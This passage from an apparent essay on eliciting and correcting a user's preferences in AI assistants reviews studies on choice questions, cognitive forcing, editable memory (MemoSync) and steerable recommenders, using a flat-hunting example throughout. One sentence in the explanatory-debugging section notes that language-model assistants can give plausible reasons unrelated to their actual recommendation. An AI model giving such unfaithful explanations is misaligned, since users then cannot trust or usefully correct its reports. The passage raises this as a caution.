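Suppose the rival entry gives quiet and commute equal weight. Flat F scores 7 for quiet and 3 for commute, and flat G scores 4 and 7. With weights (2, 1), F totals 17 and G totals 15. With weights (1, 1), F totals 10 and G totals 11. Under the Boltzmann model of error, she would pick F 88% of the time if the entry is right and 27% of the time if the rival is right, or roughly 90% and 30%.

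The assistant starts out 80% confident in the entry. If she picks F, its confidence rises to

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 = 92%

If she picks G, its confidence falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 = 36%

An approval button is much less informative. If reviewers approve 95% of right entries and 85% of wrong ones, an approval raises confidence that an entry is right from 80% to 82%, and a rejection lowers it from 80% to 57%.

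One bit is what you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. On average, her choice between the flats gives the assistant 0.21 bits and her verdict on the entry gives it 0.015, so the choice is about 14 times as informative. Even if choosing takes her 20 seconds and approving takes five, the choice yields about 3.5 times as much information per second.

This advantage depends on her answering reliably. If she would pick F 60% of the time when the entry is right and 40% when it is wrong, picking F would raise confidence in the entry to only 86%. Her choice also doesn't show why she made it. If she picks G, she may care equally about quiet and commute, or she may have noticed that F is a dark basement.

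### Questions people can answer

A system that looks only for the question that would rule out the most possibilities can end up asking one the user can't answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second. It could halve the range by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but nobody could tell those speeds apart. They also prove that volume removal, a popular method for choosing questions, gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are identical.

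Their alternative picks the question with the largest value of

the system's uncertainty about her answer − her own uncertainty when she answers

For flats F and G, this is 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21 bits. For two identical flats, it is 1 − 1 = 0. The best question is therefore one whose answer the system can't predict but the user finds obvious.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot throwing objects into baskets, and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They found the new questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the system had learned from those questions. The researchers had first asked participants to rank the features in plain language to encourage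 consistent answers, so participants may have been more consistent than ordinary users.

The paper also describes two ways to save users effort. The first is an "About Equal" button, which reduced wrong answers in tests with simulated users and would let the flat-hunter say that two flats seem the same to her. The second is to stop asking when the best remaining question would take more effort than its information justifies. After she picks F once, a second question of the same quality would give only 0.10 bits. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of her time to spend per bit, probably more for a year's tenancy than for a film.

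Free-form corrections need similar care, because one correction can have several explanations. Suppose the assistant recommends flat A and she says she would rather have flat B, which is noisier but closer to work and gets much more daylight. A system that adjusts all its weights at once would lower the weight on quiet and raise the weights on commute and daylight, even if she objected only to living in a basement. *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy et al., 2018), a study of people correcting a robot by hand, proposes updating the weight of only one feature per correction. Bıyık and colleagues cite it in support of a scoring rule that favours questions where one feature differs much more than the rest, though they tested that rule only on simulated users.

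In the flat search, the assistant could ask, "Was it the light?" She could answer in a couple of seconds, and the assistant would leave its weight on quiet unchanged. This works well for finding out which feature she minded, but it can't establish how much she values one feature relative to another. Her choice between two flats that differ only in quiet would show whether she likes quiet, but not how much commuting she would accept to get it.

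### Explanations that users can correct

In explanatory debugging, a system explains how it made each prediction, and the user explains any corrections back to it. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) compared a prototype with a traditional learning system in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. Participants using the prototype understood it 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is one of the few designs that seem to save users effort, at least once they have read the explanations.

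The approach suits the kind of checking that people did well in Yun and colleagues' interviews, where a participant could see that a cheap kebab was weak evidence of what they valued. If an assistant writes "I left out flat B because you asked about noise in March", the flat-hunter can reply that she was asking for a friend, even if she doesn't know how much weight she gives to quiet. But an explanation that reads "because quiet counts twice as much" is still hard for her to check, because she can understand the system better without knowing her own weights any better.

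The result also predates assistants built on large language models, which can write a plausible reason that had little to do with their recommendation. A user who corrects a reason that played no part in the recommendation has wasted her effort.

### Answering before the machine does

Making people give their own answer before they see the machine's can reduce automation bias. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs. The term comes from medicine, where it refers to devices such as checklists that interrupt quick, habitual judgement.

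In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these designs online with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. In one design, they answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to click to see it. Other participants either saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence level, or had no AI. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the findings don't depend on how good AI was in 2021.

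| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

When the simulated AI made a mistake, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and left it off its list. Anyone could have discovered this by comparing the list with the photograph. Almost half of the people working alone found the right ingredient, but only 8% of those shown the AI's suggestion immediately did. This is a bad sign for users' ability to check scope conditions, because someone reading a memory summary has to notice that a condition is missing without even a photograph to compare it with.

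When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered roughly half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing its suggestion. But accuracy at finding the right ingredient across all the questions was about the same, at 57% with the forcing designs and 56% when people saw the suggestion at once. People must therefore have done slightly worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. A forcing design in a profile review might likewise raise the false alarm rate along with the catch rate. The three designs also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to having people answer first.

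Participants rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64) but no more difficult. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings might choose the wrong one. Buçinca and colleagues warn that the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. This was true for getting the whole replacement right, but they and other participants improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies the approach to AI-assisted writing and cautions that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance and trust.

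Before seeing the assistant's estimate, the flat-hunter could say how many extra minutes of commuting she would accept for a quiet street. This should stop the estimate from influencing her first answer, but she could still abandon that answer afterwards. The doctoral student had already given his own rating for national security when he accepted the AI's low one. A safer design would keep both answers and test the difference with a choice between flats.

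### Talking it through

Some preferences may not exist in any definite form until someone asks about them. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model led people through a dialogue in which they criticised an AI agent's behaviour and worked out what they wanted from it. A second language model then used the dialogue to score new behaviour on the person's behalf. In studies with 30 participants, this personal reward model was 9–12% more accurate than similar models built without the reflection, and it needed fewer examples than standard supervised learning.

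Dialogue is well suited to finding scope conditions, because a user who criticises a recommendation will often say when it would have been fine. A page of stored entries wouldn't prompt the flat-hunter to say how long she could tolerate noise, but if the assistant shows her a noisy flat, she might say, "Not for a year, but I'd put up with it for three months."

However, a dialogue may shape the preferences it records. Blair and colleagues describe users as constructing their preferences, and people in the choice blindness experiments sometimes adopted an opinion after arguing for it. If the model becomes more accurate, the dialogue could have uncovered what the user already wanted, or it could have given her a clearer view that was easier to predict. Asking her to choose between flats a month later, without the dialogue in front of her, would help to show which happened. A dialogue also takes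 much longer than a few choices between flats, so it best suits decisions she would want to think about anyway.

### Managing the memory together

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with MemoSync is the largest recent test of shared control over an AI's memory. In it, people reviewed what a coding agent proposed to remember. Before each task, MemoSync listed new items, possible conflicts and the memories it planned to use. While the agent worked, it cited the memories it was relying on in its replies, and afterwards a separate check reported whether it had followed each one. MemoSync applies the idea behind explanatory debugging to current AI agents.

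The experiment randomly gave people MemoSync, an automatic memory or a plain text file that both they and the agent could edit.

| Result | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Text file |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well stored items matched what users wanted | 88% | 78% | 66% |
| Score on the programming tasks | 60% | 48% | 51% |
| Gap between how far users thought items were applied and how far they were (1–5 scale) | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

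The text file let people edit everything in the memory, but it had the worst match. The researchers suggest that people lost track of the file as it grew, which would make it hard to know where to look. In the later trial, one developer's own file had passed 2,000 lines.

The 88% is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from users' own ratings. Someone who gave every item a 5 would have scored 100%. She would also have scored 100% on the main measure of whether users knew what the memory contained, because every item in the questionnaire was in the memory. People who had just approved an item may well have rated it more generously. The programming scores don't have this problem, but MemoSync was already ahead in the first session. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because it extracted and selected useful memories from the start. It is therefore unclear how much of the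 improvement came from the users' reviews.

MemoSync also asked users to file each item under one session, one project or all their work, a simple kind of scope condition. Users agreed with the stored scope 76% of the time, compared with 58% for the text file, but the advantage over the automatic memory wasn't statistically significant. The two websites were very similar, so a rule that carried over by mistake may have done little harm. The three categories are also much coarser than a condition like "if the let is temporary".

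The people who did this reviewing reported no greater workload than the other groups, and the researchers detected no difference in the time spent on the tasks. However, when nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, some wanted fewer confirmations. One thought the system should save a naming preference as soon as the developer stated it. This seems right for anything a user has just said outright, though confirmations are more valuable for what the system has inferred.

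### Whether an edit changes the recommendations

An informative correction still has to change what the system does. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) built a recommender for films and hotels that works from a written profile. They took 200 users whose profiles didn't mention a given feature and had a language model add a liking for it. For every feature they tested, the share of top ten recommendations with that feature rose. No real users made edits, though, and the system had trouble with added dislikes because it had learned mostly from positive profiles.

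Mamie and van den Bergh's 2026 reproduction of this system was the film recommender that barely responded to a rewritten profile. They also found that the match between a profile and a particular film accounted for only 4% of the variation in predicted ratings when the system was given titles alone, or 16% when it was also given descriptions.

In a further test, for each user, they hid one film the user had liked among 99 the user had never rated or reviewed. Using descriptions, the system placed the liked film at the 51st percentile on average; guessing would give the 50th. A list of the most popular films did better, at the 70th, and an older method trained to rank films reached the 81st. The edits therefore failed largely because the system had learned little about matching films to people.

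Ramos and colleagues' result may still be partly right. They edited many users' profiles, while the reproduction's test of edits compared only three short texts and so could have missed a small effect. Both studies used GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, score films directly from the profile. They simulated requests for more or less of 94 kinds of content (19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as a dog dying). For each request, the system ranked 50 films that had the content and 50 that didn't. The table shows the change in how often the film with the content ranked higher, as a share of the 2,500 possible pairs of one film with the content and one without.

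| Request | Genres | Content warnings | Content warnings, with each film labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show more | +11.0 points | +3.2 points | +12.1 points |
| Show less | −6.5 points | −1.7 points | −17.2 points |

Most requests moved the ranking in the right direction, but usually not by much. Across all 94 kinds of content, asking for less changed the order of about 65 of the 2,500 pairs. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies changed the order of only about three, so a user who made that request would almost certainly still be shown such films.

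The last column shows that the same requests worked far better when the researchers added information about whether each film contained the content. The model could interpret the requests but had lacked enough information about the films. An assistant could have the same trouble with "avoid noisy streets" if the listings don't mention noise, and editing the profile more carefully wouldn't fix it. Larger current models probably have more information about films, but not necessarily about the street outside a particular flat.

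Another common and faster way to rank films is by how similar their text is to the profile's. With this method, asking for less of something produced more of it, by 4.7 points, because any mention of a topic made the profile more similar to films about it. Zhou and colleagues also found that rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence. They point out that rewriting would take users the most effort, although they didn't measure effort.

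All these tests concern preference entries. None involved changing "twice as much" to "one and a half times as much" or adding an exception for temporary lets, so they give no direct evidence of whether a system would follow such an edit.

### Controls that do nothing

Users may not notice when an edit has no effect. *The illusion of control* (2018), by Kristen Vaccaro and others, reported that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they had settings for it, even if the settings did nothing. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, found a much smaller effect.

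Even a small effect makes satisfaction a poor test of whether an edit box works. Satisfaction can also stay the same when results improve. MemoSync's users got better results than the other groups but rated their system no more usable. A company would learn more by making edits for some simulated users and checking whether the recommendations change as they should, as Zhou and colleagues did.

A user can run a small version of this test herself if the system immediately shows the effect of an edit, as TalkTuner did when people changed a trait and asked for a new answer. If the entry is a priority, the page could list the top five flats beside it and reorder them as she changes its weight. She would then see if the order didn't change. She might also find the weight easier to judge by looking at flats instead of a number.

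### Proposals that still need testing

Some of the most common proposals have little direct evidence behind them. Zhang and colleagues interviewed people in China, who repeatedly asked for more control over what an assistant remembers. The researchers propose showing where each memory came from, holding new memories as "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects them, and treating important inferences as hypotheses for the user to confirm. They didn't build or test any of this, and they acknowledge that more control can mean more mental effort.

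Showing the evidence beside each entry would help users spot entries based on a misread receipt or a question they asked for a friend. But in Buçinca and colleagues' study, most participants who saw the AI's suggestion at once, along with an explanation, followed the AI when it was wrong. An entry with three quoted messages beneath it may look well supported even if the messages don't support it. A fair trial would show some users real evidence and others irrelevant messages from their own chats, and compare how many wrong entries each group caught.

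If companies planted false facts to find out who is reading, three would usually be enough. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss all three less than 1% of the time, compared with 61% for one who catches 15%. Zhang and colleagues similarly disguised an attention check as a memory item in the MemoSync questionnaire. They excluded only four of 136 recruits, for failing attention checks or not completing the sessions, so most of these paid participants were at least reading. People at home might read less carefully, and some would resent the trick.

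The pending state has been only partly tested, because MemoSync held proposed items for approval but mostly dealt with coding rules. Reviewing entries need not take long. The 65 people with memory entries in Dash and colleagues' data had about 32 each, which would take around five minutes to review at ten seconds an entry. The harder problem is what to do with entries that nobody reviews. If the assistant uses them anyway, marking them "pending" doesn't hold them back. If it ignores them, a user who never opens the page loses most of the benefit of memory. The assistant also couldn't hold inferences for approval if it makes them afresh for each answer.

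As a compromise, the assistant could use a pending inference cautiously and ask about it only when the answer would change a recommendation. It could leave "quiet counts twice as much" unconfirmed for months while one flat is clearly best whatever weight quiet gets. When F and G both come up for rent, it would show her the pair and ask which she prefers, a comparison she would have to make anyway.
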